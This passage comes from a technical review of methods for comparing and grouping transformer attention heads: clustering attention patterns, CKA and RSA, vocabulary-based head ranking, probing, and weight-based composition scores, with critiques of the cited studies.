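| 7B | 7.55 | 7.17 | 9.29 |
| 15B | 9.57 | 10.05 | 7.59 |

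Using another model's AP-MAE raises the error by 7–9% between the 3B and 7B models, and by 22–40% in comparisons with the 15B model. The paper describes the loss of accuracy on unseen models as minimal, noting that the errors are often within one standard deviation of each other. That is fair for the 3B and 7B models, but less so when the 15B model is involved. The standard deviations probably describe how much individual patterns vary, so differences between averages can be real even when they are smaller than one standard deviation. All three models belong to one family, so this tests transfer between sizes, not between unrelated models.

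Once trained, the encoder turns any pattern into 512 numbers. The researchers collected 110,000 patterns from each head, covering 11 tasks such as completing a variable name, closing a bracket and processing random tokens. The largest model alone produced 211 million patterns, too many to cluster together, so the researchers clustered each head's patterns separately. AP-MAE's clusters can therefore show how varied a head's attention is, but they don't sort heads into kinds, because a cluster in one head has no established counterpart in another.

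Some heads had very many clusters (the paper's colour scale is marked up to 200), while most heads in the 3B model had only a few. The paper suggests that some heads become more varied as models grow, but the 15B model had fewer highly varied heads than the 7B model.

The clusters included the familiar diagonal and vertical lines. The diagonal pattern that the paper likens to an induction head has its strongest attention on the last few tokens, as would a head that simply attends to nearby tokens. Other clusters contained square blocks with diagonals inside them, which the researchers believed were undocumented. These squares disappeared when the input was random tokens, which the paper takes as a sign that they reflect meaningful computation. They could also just reflect the layout of Java code, which is full of nested blocks and near-identical lines. Either way, templates for single target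 tokens would probably have missed them.

The researchers next tested whether the clusters could predict if StarCoder2's output was correct. For each prediction, they recorded which cluster each head's pattern fell into, and trained a separate classifier for each task on these records. Half of the examples were correct, so guessing would have scored 50%. Accuracy was 55–60% for variable names, true-or-false values, text strings and randomly chosen pieces of code. It was highest, at just over 70%, when the 15B model predicted the end of a line. Attention patterns therefore contain some information about correctness, but not much for most of these tasks. The paper doesn't compare the classifier with simpler predictors, such as the probability that StarCoder2 gave to its own answer, so it is unclear whether the patterns add any information beyond what those predictors provide.

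The classifier relied on a few heads, which differed between tasks. Zeroing some of the most influential heads in the 15B model produced a net gain of 271 correct end-of-line predictions out of 2,000, which is the 13.6% improvement in the paper's summary. The model had originally got half of those 2,000 cases wrong, so the gain in normal use could be quite different. Zeroing more of these heads, typically a few hundred, made every prediction wrong.

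### Choosing the number of clusters

Adding clusters always allows a closer fit, until every head has its own cluster. Researchers therefore need a rule for choosing how many clusters to use, and different rules can give different numbers.

In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied two protein language models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, which treat each amino acid as a token. They examined how the models fill in a hidden amino acid when a similar stretch appears elsewhere in the protein. They identified the heads that consistently mattered for this task, 149 of 1,152 in ESM-3 and 102 of 648 in ESM-C, and described each by nine features instead of its raw attention pattern. These included an induction score, the entropy of the head's attention, how constant the distance to its main target was, and how strongly it favoured particular amino acids. They then ran k-means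 with every number of clusters from 2 to 10, but two common rules for choosing the number of clusters disagreed.

The elbow rule uses inertia, the sum of squared distances between the heads and their cluster centres. Inertia falls as clusters are added, and the rule picks the point where the fall slows sharply. The silhouette rule instead asks how much closer each head is to its own cluster than to the next one. If $a$ is a head's average distance to the other members of its cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is

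$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A head with $a = 2$ and $b = 5$ has a silhouette of 0.6. The rule picks the number of clusters with the highest average silhouette.

The silhouette rule can favour merging groups that are distinct but close together. Suppose six heads are at positions 0, 1, 4, 5, 20 and 21 on a line. Treating them as three pairs gives an average silhouette of 0.81. Merging the first two pairs raises it to 0.87, because the merged cluster is so far from the last pair.

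| | ESM-3 | ESM-C |
|---|---|---|
| Elbow rule | 3 clusters | 3 clusters |
| Silhouette rule | 3 clusters | 2 clusters |
| Heads attending at a fixed distance | 99 | 62 |
| Heads favouring certain amino acids | 43 | 28 |
| Induction heads | 7 | 12 |

Pomerants and colleagues used three clusters for each model because k-means with two tended to merge the fixed-distance heads with the heads that favour certain amino acids, which they considered functionally different. So the disagreement in ESM-C is mainly about whether those 90 heads form one group or two. The case for a separate induction group is much stronger, because its heads in ESM-C have an average induction score of 0.49, compared with 0.03 and 0.04 for the other groups.

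Pomerants and colleagues also checked that the three clusters differed significantly on every feature. This is weak evidence that the groups are real, because k-means formed the clusters from the same features and would produce differences even if the heads had no natural groups. They had noticed the same three behaviours by eye before designing the features, and they acknowledge that hand-made features may miss others.

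The same procedure can produce very different numbers of clusters in different models. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models sequences such as AAABAAA, where the correct continuation is B. In each model they took the 20 heads whose outputs best matched recordings of human brain activity on the same task, and clustered them by how they divided their attention among the seven elements. They found between 3 and 13 clusters per model. With 13 clusters, at least six contain only one head.

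The kinds of pattern varied less between models than the number of clusters did. In all 17 models, one of the three largest clusters resembled a "novelty" profile, in which heads attend more to an element that appears only once. In 13 models, one of the three resembled a "repetition" profile. But in the average model, 47% of all heads matched the novelty profile, so any 20 heads would probably include about nine that match. The profile's recurrence is therefore not specific to heads that resemble brain activity.

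Some methods choose the number of clusters automatically. *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (2026), which groups redundant heads to remove some of them, uses the Kneedle algorithm to find the bend in a curve. The algorithm that clustered AP-MAE's patterns chooses the number based on where the data are dense. Researchers then don't have to judge a plot by eye, but these algorithms have their own settings, such as the minimum cluster size.

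### What counts as the same pattern

The choice of signature and distance can matter more than the number of clusters. The table compares three of the measures above on some simple pairs of heads:

| Pair of heads | Jensen–Shannon | Guan's 21 features | Pomerants's fixed-distance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token back and two tokens back | Very different | Same, unless the text is very short | Same |
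| Previous token and next token | Very different | Same | Same |
| Previous token and first token | Very different | Different | Different |

Guan's features combine attention to the left and to the right, so they cannot separate the previous-token heads from the next-token heads that Clark and colleagues found in BERT. Pomerants's score measures only whether the distance stays constant, so a head that always attends 40 tokens back gets the same score as a previous-token head.

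Text length affects these measures in different ways. Jensen–Shannon divergence requires both heads to process the same text, divided into the same tokens. Guan's distance bands get wider as the text gets longer, so a head that always attends 15 tokens away falls in the second band in a 160-token text but the first in a 320-token text. AP-MAE avoids this problem by using only 256-token texts, so its results don't show how the clusters would change at other lengths. It can group similar diagonals at different positions, but it put similar square blocks of different sizes into separate clusters.

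None of these comparisons directly shows why a head attends to a token. If every adjective in a text came just before its noun, a head that attends to adjectives and a head that attends to the previous token could have identical rows for all the nouns. More varied text would separate them under Jensen–Shannon divergence. Averaging over many texts, as Guan and colleagues did, can hide the difference again, because a head that follows grammar or repetition attends to tokens at many distances and may look on average like a head with broad attention. This is probably one reason their four types include no syntactic or induction type.

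To deal with this, Pinier and colleagues removed each head's general preference for certain positions before matching the head to the novelty and repetition profiles. A head that always attends to the last element would then match neither profile. The matching depends only on how a head's attention shifts when the sequence changes, for example from AAABAAA to ABABCDC.

Heads can also be compared without considering where they attend. Książek, Suszyński and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, did this for image models, where the tokens are patches of a picture. For each of 50,000 images, they recorded only the largest weight that each head gave to any patch from the token that summarises the image. They then grouped heads whose largest weights rose and fell together. This produced an early-layer group and a late-layer group,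 with a few late heads in the early group. Under this measure, two heads can be in the same group even if they attend to opposite corners of every image.

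## How are heads compared by what they write?

Because heads with identical attention patterns can write different things, researchers also compare the output vectors $o_i^h$ themselves.

### Size and spread of a head's output

The simplest signature is the output norm, the average length of the output over $n$ positions:

$$\text{norm}_h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert o_i^h \rVert$$

The norm of a head's output shows when the head writes almost nothing despite a high attention score, as a first-token head can. But a large norm doesn't establish that a head matters, since later components may not use what it writes, or another head may cancel it.

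The norm of a head's output also depends on the type of attention it uses. *HydraHead* replaces standard attention in three quarters of a model's heads with linear attention, which needs less computation because the amount grows only in proportion to the length of the text. In the last layer, the linear heads' outputs were up to 6.2 times as large as those of the standard heads. The model therefore rescales all the heads' outputs before combining them. Without this step, accuracy at finding a single fact in a long text fell from 98.7% to 85.1%.

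The participation ratio estimates how many directions a head's output uses. If $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the outputs (the variances along its principal directions), then

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

The ratio is 100/66, or about 1.5, for variances of 8, 1 and 1, and 3 for three equal variances. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), which applies the ratio to the whole residual stream, interprets it as the number of equally active dimensions that would produce the same value. For a single head, the ratio can't exceed $d_{\text{head}}$, the length of its value vectors.

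A head that only marks adjectives might have a ratio near 1. A head that copies the identity of each token needs many directions, so a high ratio doesn't mean that a head performs several functions. The ratio also doesn't depend on which directions the head uses or how strongly it writes.

Subtracting the average output first can change the result. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which measures the variety of language models' answers, subtracts it because the average direction otherwise dominates. If a head writes nearly the same vector everywhere, its ratio is close to 1 without the subtraction, but after the subtraction the ratio describes only the small remaining variations.

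### Heads in the same model

All the heads in a model write to the same residual stream, so researchers can compare their outputs directly. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

*HydraHead* reports a 448-by-448 matrix of these similarities for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 28 layers of 16 heads. Similarity between heads in the same layer varied widely, and most layers contained at least one almost orthogonal pair. *HydraHead* concludes that heads within a layer are not redundant copies.

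This evidence is weaker than it may sound, because each layer has 120 pairs of heads and the finding concerns only the least similar pair. In a space of about 2,000 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. The paper also contrasts the heads with whole layers, whose outputs change smoothly from one layer to the next. If those outputs include the residual stream, neighbouring layers would be similar anyway, because they share nearly everything that earlier components have added.

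The paper's second comparison used the logit lens, which multiplies an internal vector by the model's output matrix to see which tokens score highest. In the middle and late layers, many different tokens scored highest for the 16 heads.

Interventions provide the stronger evidence that heads in a layer differ. The researchers gave the model a long text containing a fact to retrieve, then replaced one head's output with the output it produced on a copy of the text containing a different answer. They measured how far this shifted the model's output towards the other answer, and traced which earlier heads fed into the important ones. They called a head critical if it accounted for at least 1% of the full difference in the model's output between the two texts, and replaceable if it accounted for less than 0.5%.

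By this standard, 29 heads were critical, 407 were replaceable and 12 fell in between. Ten layers contained both critical and replaceable heads. The paper describes the critical heads as scattered, but the mixed layers it lists are all among the last nine, so depth still matters. Within a layer, a few heads had most of the importance. The average Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, was 0.62, and the highest was 0.92, close to the maximum possible for 16 heads, 0.94.

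Disabling the few highest-ranked heads, about 1% of the total, made retrieval collapse, while disabling the same number of random heads left it almost perfect. "Replaceable" has a narrow meaning here, though. Keeping standard attention in 10% of the hybrid model's heads is more than enough to include every critical head, yet the model scored lower than when it kept 25%. Its score fell from 38.4% to 18.7% on harder retrieval tasks and from 31.7% to 26.0% on hard reasoning tasks.

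### Heads in different models

Cosine similarity doesn't work between models because the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary. Apart from some details of normalisation, you could rotate a model's residual stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get the same predictions. Two training runs could therefore produce heads that do the same thing but write in unrelated directions. If the models' residual streams have different widths, the cosine isn't defined.

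The solution is to compare relations between outputs instead of the outputs themselves. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, does this in three steps:

1. Run both heads on the same inputs and record their outputs.
2. For each head, measure the distance between its outputs for every pair of inputs. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* calls the resulting table a representational dissimilarity matrix.
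3. Calculate the correlation between the two heads' tables.

*Representational geometry* points out that comparing raw activity would require matching individual neurons in one system with units in the other, which is difficult and usually takes separate data. Distance tables avoid this problem, so Pinier and colleagues could use them to compare heads with human brain recordings.

Suppose three heads process four words. Heads A and C write vectors with two coordinates, and head B belongs to another model and writes three:

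| Word | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| fox | (0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| foxes | (1, 0) | (1, 1, 3) | (3, 0) |
| car | (0, 3) | (7, 1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| cars | (1, 3) | (7, 1, 3) | (3, 1) |

The distances are:

| Pair | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| fox, foxes | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| fox, car | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| fox, cars | 3.16 | 6.32 | 3.16 |
| foxes, car | 3.16 | 6.32 | 3.16 |
| foxes, cars | 3 | 6 | 1 |
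| car, cars | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Every distance for B is twice the corresponding distance for A, so their correlation is 1. Both heads mainly separate animals from vehicles. Head C mainly separates singular from plural, and its correlation with A is −0.38. If researchers correlate the ranks of the distances instead, which is also common, the correlation between A and C is +0.5. With so few inputs, even the sign depends on the type of correlation.

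Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the same kind of structure without building distance tables. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two heads' outputs, with one row per input and with each column's average subtracted. The most common version, linear CKA, is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. For A and B it is 1. For A and C, the numerator is 18 and the denominator 82, which gives 0.22.

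Linear CKA ignores rotations, reflections, uniform scaling and the addition of a constant vector. So does RSA with ordinary distances, as in the example. If RSA uses cosine distance, it ignores the length of each individual output, but adding a constant vector can change the result.

Both measures are sensitive to unequal stretching. Head C is head A with one coordinate tripled and the other divided by three, so the two contain the same information. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, is unaffected by invertible linear transformations, so it would score A and C as identical.

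*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), which introduced CKA as a tool for comparing neural networks, argues that a similarity measure should ignore rotation and uniform scaling but not every invertible transformation. Several other measures had failed to match corresponding layers in networks that differed only in their random seed, as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recounts. For heads, the choice of measure depends on the purpose. CCA is suitable for testing whether two heads carry the same information, while CKA and RSA also take into account which distinctions the heads write most strongly.

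Most published CKA comparisons concern whole layers. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) stacks the attention outputs for every token in a test set into one matrix per layer, then compares all 435 pairs of 30 refits. The same calculation works for a single head, and researchers have also used it to compare the residual streams of refits. Both models have to process the same tokens in the same order, which takes extra work if their tokenizers differ. *Unraveling Syntax* also notes that CKA doesn't identify which features two models share.

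### How CKA can mislead

CKA can be high for unrelated outputs if there are too few inputs. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the score expected by chance grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs. If two unrelated heads spread their outputs evenly over $d$ dimensions and $n$ inputs, the expected score is approximately $d/(n+d)$. With 64 dimensions, that is 0.5 for 64 tokens, 0.09 for 640 and 0.01 for 6,400. Single heads are less affected than whole layers because their outputs have fewer dimensions.

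Corrections for this bias don't remove it entirely. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) found that a popular corrected version is still biased, and more so for representations with more dimensions. According to *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026), no unbiased estimator of CKA exists, and dividing by the scale of the data increases the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate.

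Searching for the best match also inflates scores, because some pairs will score well by luck. Gröger and colleagues describe this problem for layers, but it is much larger for heads. Comparing two refits of GPT-2 small involves 144 pairs of layers and 20,736 pairs of heads.

Gröger and colleagues shuffle one model's outputs so that they no longer correspond to the right inputs, recalculate the score, and repeat this many times. They count only the amount by which the real score exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones. Researchers who report the best match among many pairs have to repeat the whole search after each shuffle. This correction removed most of the evidence from CKA and similar measures that larger models converge on the same representations, but agreement about which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours remained. For heads, shuffling whole passages is probably safer than shuffling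 single tokens, because adjacent tokens aren't independent.

A CKA score can also be too low. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations can lower the score towards zero. Two heads may therefore score low only because one of them also writes something unrelated.

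Finally, the result depends on the inputs. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) distinguishes random sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows, from biased sampling, which gives the wrong answer at any sample size. It adds that CKA and RSA can respond differently to the same bias. An induction head and a first-token head might look alike on any amount of text without repeated words.

### Ranking heads by the concepts they write

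RSA and CKA can establish that two heads are similar without revealing what either one writes. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, interpret outputs using the model's own vocabulary. The output matrix contains one direction for each token, so the researchers approximate a head's outputs as a combination of a few token directions. An algorithm called simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit chooses them:

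1. Find the token direction that best matches the head's outputs over all the inputs together.
2. Calculate the combination of the chosen directions that comes closest to the outputs.
3. Subtract this approximation and repeat the search on what remains.

In Mistral-7B, an open model with 1,024 heads, the first five tokens for one head were "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February". For another head, they were "COVID", "Soviet", "Obama", "Biden" and "Clinton".

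To find the heads for a chosen concept, such as countries, the researchers allow only the directions of words on a list. They then rank heads by the share of variance these directions explain, typically after 50 steps. This share doesn't depend on the norm of a head's output, so a head that writes very little could still rank highly.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) relates this procedure to TextSpan, a method for labelling heads in vision models. TextSpan has been most useful for CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space, where whole phrases can serve as the directions. In *DeAR*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied it to the last four layers of a CLIP image encoder. One head's top phrases all described colours, such as "Image with a red color", and another's described places, such as "Photo taken in Paris, France". They then grouped the phrases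 by meaning and calculated the entropy of each head's distribution over the groups. Low entropy marks a specialist, and they assume that high entropy marks a generalist, though it could instead mean that none of the available phrases describes the head well.

Basile and colleagues tested their rankings by reversing the sign of the selected heads' outputs. This is a stronger intervention than zeroing the outputs, because the model receives the opposite of what each head wrote. For comparison, they did the same to ten sets of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

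Reversing eight heads in Mistral-7B (0.8% of the total) noticeably reduced performance on trivia questions whose answer was a country. Performance on other questions fell more gradually, and reversing random heads had no significant effect. Reversing heads chosen with the logit lens reduced performance equally on both kinds of question, so those heads mattered for answering questions but weren't specific to countries.

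The researchers also selected heads using a list of toxic words. The table shows how many toxic responses remained on two sets of prompts, relative to the unedited model:

| Heads reversed | Share of all heads | Web prompts: selected | Web prompts: random | Engineered prompts: selected | Engineered prompts: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | 0.83 | 1.02 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
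| 32 | 3.1% | 0.66 | 1.13 | 0.49 | 0.95 |

According to the paper's summary, editing as few as 1% of heads can reliably suppress or enhance a concept. Editing eight heads removed about a sixth of toxic responses, and halving them on the engineered prompts required editing 32.

The effect was larger for image captions. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which answers questions about images, reversing 16 heads removed almost all colour words from captions, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed above 80% of its original value. The same was true of words for sentiment and quantity. Multiplying the outputs of 32 selected heads by five increased the target words by more than 60%.

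These results are good evidence that the selected heads influence the chosen words, but they don't show that the heads do nothing else. Basile and colleagues also acknowledge that an incomplete or noisy word list can select the wrong heads.

### Probing for cognitive functions

Some proposed functions, such as logical reasoning, have no obvious word list. In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for these functions with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. They used GPT-4o to break 570 questions into 3,402 subquestions and label each with one of eight functions, including retrieval, knowledge recall, mathematical calculation and decision-making. Human annotators checked the labels.

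The researchers then recorded every head's output while six models answered the subquestions. They averaged each head's output over the five most important tokens of each answer and trained the probe to predict the function from these averages. They scored each head by multiplying its output by the gradient of the probe's prediction, which estimates how much that output contributed to the prediction.

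If a probe succeeds, the outputs contain information that distinguishes the labels on these questions, but the model may not use it. The information also might not be about the function itself. Maths questions contain more numbers, so a head that responds to digits could look like a maths head. A head can also score low despite carrying useful information, because if two heads carry the same information, the probe needs only one of them. The researchers also added the layer's average output to each head's vector, so part of a head's score may come from other heads in the layer.

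They therefore tested the selected heads by scaling their outputs down to almost nothing. The table gives the percentage of answers from Llama-3.1-8B that stayed close to the original:

| Function | Selected heads suppressed | Same number of random heads suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 8 | 85 |
| Knowledge recall | 38 | 84 |
| Decision-making | 5 | 91 |
| Mathematical calculation | 66 | 83 |

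Most results in the other models were similar, but there were exceptions. In Llama-3.2-3B, suppressing the maths heads preserved 80% of maths answers, compared with 70% for random heads. In Qwen3-8B, suppressing the logic heads did no more damage than suppressing random ones.

A large effect also doesn't show that a head is specific to one function. In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing the retrieval heads left only 33% of knowledge-recall answers intact, slightly fewer than suppressing the recall heads did. However, a second measure, which scores the similarity of the answers, showed more damage from suppressing the recall heads. The separation was clearer in Qwen3-8B, where suppressing the retrieval heads left 58% of recall answers intact and suppressing the recall heads left 30%.

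The heads also affected performance on tests beyond the original questions. Suppressing the maths heads in Qwen3-8B reduced its accuracy on 100 school maths problems from 94% to 34%, although the study doesn't report the effect of suppressing random heads on this test. Strengthening the maths heads left accuracy at 94%. Strengthening the retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B raised its score on a reading test from 57% to 63%, or three more correct answers out of 49.

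## What can be read from a head's weights?

Nearly all the signatures so far require running the model, so they can change with the text. A head's weights are the same for every text, and researchers can use them to work out which heads could pass information to each other and which tokens a head could turn into which others.

### The coupling between two heads

Elhage and colleagues introduced composition scores to test whether a head can read what a particular earlier head writes. Wang calculates the same score for every possible pair of heads in a model and calls it the coupling coefficient.

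The derivation is simplest with vectors written as columns. The earlier head, the writer, adds $Wu$ to the residual stream, where $u$ is the attention-weighted average of its inputs and $W = W_{OV}^\top$. The later head, the reader, applies a matrix $R$ to the stream, so the writer's contribution arrives as $RWu$. If $u$ were equally likely to point in any direction, the average squared length of $RWu$ would be proportional to $\lVert RW \rVert_F^2$, the sum of the squared entries of $RW$. Dividing by the sizes of the two matrices removes the effect of their scale:

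$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F \, \lVert W \rVert_F}$$

A writer can influence a later head through three channels, each with its own $R$:

| Channel | What the writer affects | $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| K-composition | The reader's keys | $W_{QK}$ |
| Q-composition | The reader's queries | $W_{QK}^\top$ |
| V-composition | The reader's values | $W_{OV}^\top$ |

A previous-token head connects to an induction head through K-composition. An earlier head can also affect a later head's queries and keys at the same time. Wang proves that the score for this route can't exceed the K- or Q-composition score, so it doesn't need a separate channel.

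The geometric meaning of $C$ comes from the singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into perpendicular directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Let $p_k$ be the share of the reader's total squared strength that belongs to its $k$-th input direction, and $q_\ell$ the corresponding share for the writer's $\ell$-th output direction. If $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between the two directions, then

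$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k \, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$$

The coefficient is therefore high when the reader responds most to the directions the writer uses most. Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, and the reader had 80% of its squared strength on the first axis and 20% on the second. Then $C^2$ would be $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$ for a writer with a 90–10 split, and 0.26 for a writer with a 10–90 split.

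The average of 0.74 and 0.26 is 0.5, or $1/d$ for a stream with $d = 2$ dimensions. This chance level is $1/d$ for any $d$. The squared cosines between one direction and $d$ perpendicular axes add up to one, so if the writer's directions are randomly oriented, each squared cosine averages $1/d$. The weights $p_k q_\ell$ also add up to one, so the average of $C^2$ is exactly $1/d$, whatever the singular values. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, this average corresponds to a $C$ of about 0.036.

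$C$ can reach 1 only if both matrices use a single direction and that direction is the same. Two heads that spread their strength evenly over the same 64 directions would have a $C$ of 0.125, even though they match perfectly. Wang therefore measures how many standard deviations $C^2$ lies from $1/d$, using an exact formula for the standard deviation under random orientations.

### Most pairs differ from chance

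Wang mapped seven models, with every head, feed-forward neuron, embedding and output matrix included. The calculation took 15 seconds for GPT-2 small and 11 minutes for Pythia 6.9B on one consumer graphics card. The table gives the percentage of head pairs at least two standard deviations above or below chance in four of the models:

| Model | K: above / below | Q: above / below | V: above / below |
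|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55 / 34 | 61 / 27 | 25 / 65 |
| Pythia 160M | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 55 / 14 | 52 / 12 | 27 / 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 84 / 4 | 50 / 10 | 31 / 50 |

Averaged over the three channels, 70–89% of each model's pairs were this far from chance. In untrained models, only 2–3% were this far above chance and 2–3% this far below. In Pythia 160M, 61% of K-composition pairs were above chance after 1,000 training steps and none were below. Most of the pairs below chance appeared later. Wang leaves open why so many V-composition pairs overlap less than random directions would.

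These differences are statistically clear, but many are small. Wang plots the chance distribution for one pair of heads in GPT-2 small. The pair scores 15.7 standard deviations above the mean of that distribution, close to the median for K-composition pairs above chance. Two heads with no overlap would score −36 on the same scale, so this pair's $C^2$ is only about 1.44 times the chance level. A pair could pass the two-standard-deviation threshold with a $C^2$ about 6% above chance.

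Random orientation is also an easy baseline to beat, because heads in a trained model share certain directions and could score above chance without having any special connection to each other. Wang pooled the couplings of all the heads to find the ten most widely used directions, then deleted the two most closely tied to position. This removed 82–96% of the copying ability of six models. It also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7 nats, so the two directions evidently matter for much more than copying.

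### Five communities in GPT-2 small

To find individual connections, Wang compares each pair with other trained pairs that use the same channel and are the same number of layers apart. Each pair's score is the distance of its $C$ from the group's median, divided by a measure of spread that a few very strong pairs can't inflate. Using the ordinary mean and standard deviation would have removed 61% of the connections. A correction for multiple testing sets the cut-off so that at most about 5% of the selected connections should be false. This guarantee assumes that most pairs in each group have no special connection.

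In GPT-2 small, 1,051 of 28,512 candidate connections passed. Long-range connections were common. Among pairs eleven layers apart, 12.5% had at least one connection, compared with 6.4% of pairs in neighbouring layers.

Wang then linked two heads if at least one channel between them had passed, weighting each link by the number of such channels. Of the model's 144 heads, 133 formed one connected graph. The Louvain algorithm divided this graph into five communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads. It searches for groups with high modularity, which is the share of link weight that falls inside groups minus the share expected from how many links each head has. Each community had heads in at least eight of the model's twelve layers.

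The modularity was 0.283, so the communities were far from isolated. The algorithm is partly random, but its results were fairly stable. Nine of ten runs gave five communities and the other gave six. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.84 between the first run and the others, with a minimum of 0.67.

All five of the model's strongest induction heads were in the 30-head community in the first run, and they stayed together in every other run. If five heads were placed at random among the 133 places, they would all land in the same community about 0.2% of the time. Head 11 in layer 4, a known previous-token head, also ranked highest in the map as a K-composition writer to each of the five. The method used no information about induction, so these results are good evidence that it can find real circuits.

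### Removing the induction community

Wang tested the community on a sequence of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The copying gain is the model's average loss on the first half minus its loss on the second. For GPT-2 small it is 12.40 nats. Wang replaced the heads' outputs with their averages and compared the loss of copying gain with that from five random sets of heads of the same size, spread over the same layers:

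| Heads removed | Number | Copying gain lost | Median for random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Rest of the community | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| Community without induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

Ablating the previous-token head and the 24 other heads together does much more damage than ablating either alone, probably because some of the 24 can do the previous-token head's job when it is missing. Ablating only the 24 is not clearly worse than ablating random heads, since ablating one of the random comparison sets removed 36.1% of the gain.

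The experiment doesn't show that the map finds the relevant heads better than attention scores do. A fairer comparison would have removed all 27 induction and previous-token heads that Balogh labelled in the same model, rather than only the top five induction heads.

The results in other models varied considerably. In this table, one set of random controls matches the number of heads in each layer, and the other matches only the total number and excludes the community's own heads:

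| Model | Community | Top five heads lost | Community lost | Layer-matched control | Size-matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
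| Pythia 2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

(The layer-matched figure for GPT-2 small differs from the 1.9% above because Wang drew new random sets. Losses above 100% mean that the repeated half became harder to predict than the first.)

GPT-2 medium provides the clearest support. Removing its top five induction heads had little effect, but removing a community of 47 heads almost eliminated copying. Removing random sets of 47 heads had almost no effect. In GPT-Neo, removing random sets of heads did so much damage that the test is uninformative, as Wang acknowledges.

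In Pythia 2.8B, the community contains 43% of all heads and more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so the layer-matched sets had to include 222 of the community's heads. The size-matched control is more informative because all 443 heads it removed came from outside the community. Removing them reduced the gain by only 2.9%. The community therefore contains the heads needed for copying, but it is too large to be a useful category. Wang tested only the community whose function was known in advance, so the functions of the other four communities in GPT-2 small remain unknown.

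### The projection kernel

Because $C$ weights each direction by its strength, a few strong directions can dominate it. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* removes the strengths and compares only the subspaces, meaning the sets of directions that each head can use. If the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, then

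$$\text{PK} = \lVert U^\top U' \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d_{\text{head}}} \cos^2\theta_i$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the principal angles between the subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other, the second is the smallest among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If two subspaces share five axes and are otherwise perpendicular, the kernel is 5. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces in GPT-2 small would score $64^2/768$, or about 5.3.

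The two measures agree up to a constant when all the strengths are equal. Otherwise, they differ in how much weight they give weak directions. Wang argues for weighting by strength because a key direction contributes nothing to the attention score if no query responds to it. But a direction with small weights can still matter if the residual stream is large in that direction, and the kernel would count it.

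Across all pairs in GPT-2 small, the two measures had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on at least one measure, the correlations fell to between −0.25 and 0.19. The selection itself causes part of this fall, because it excludes all the pairs that are low on both measures. The fall still matters because researchers usually draw only the strongest connections.

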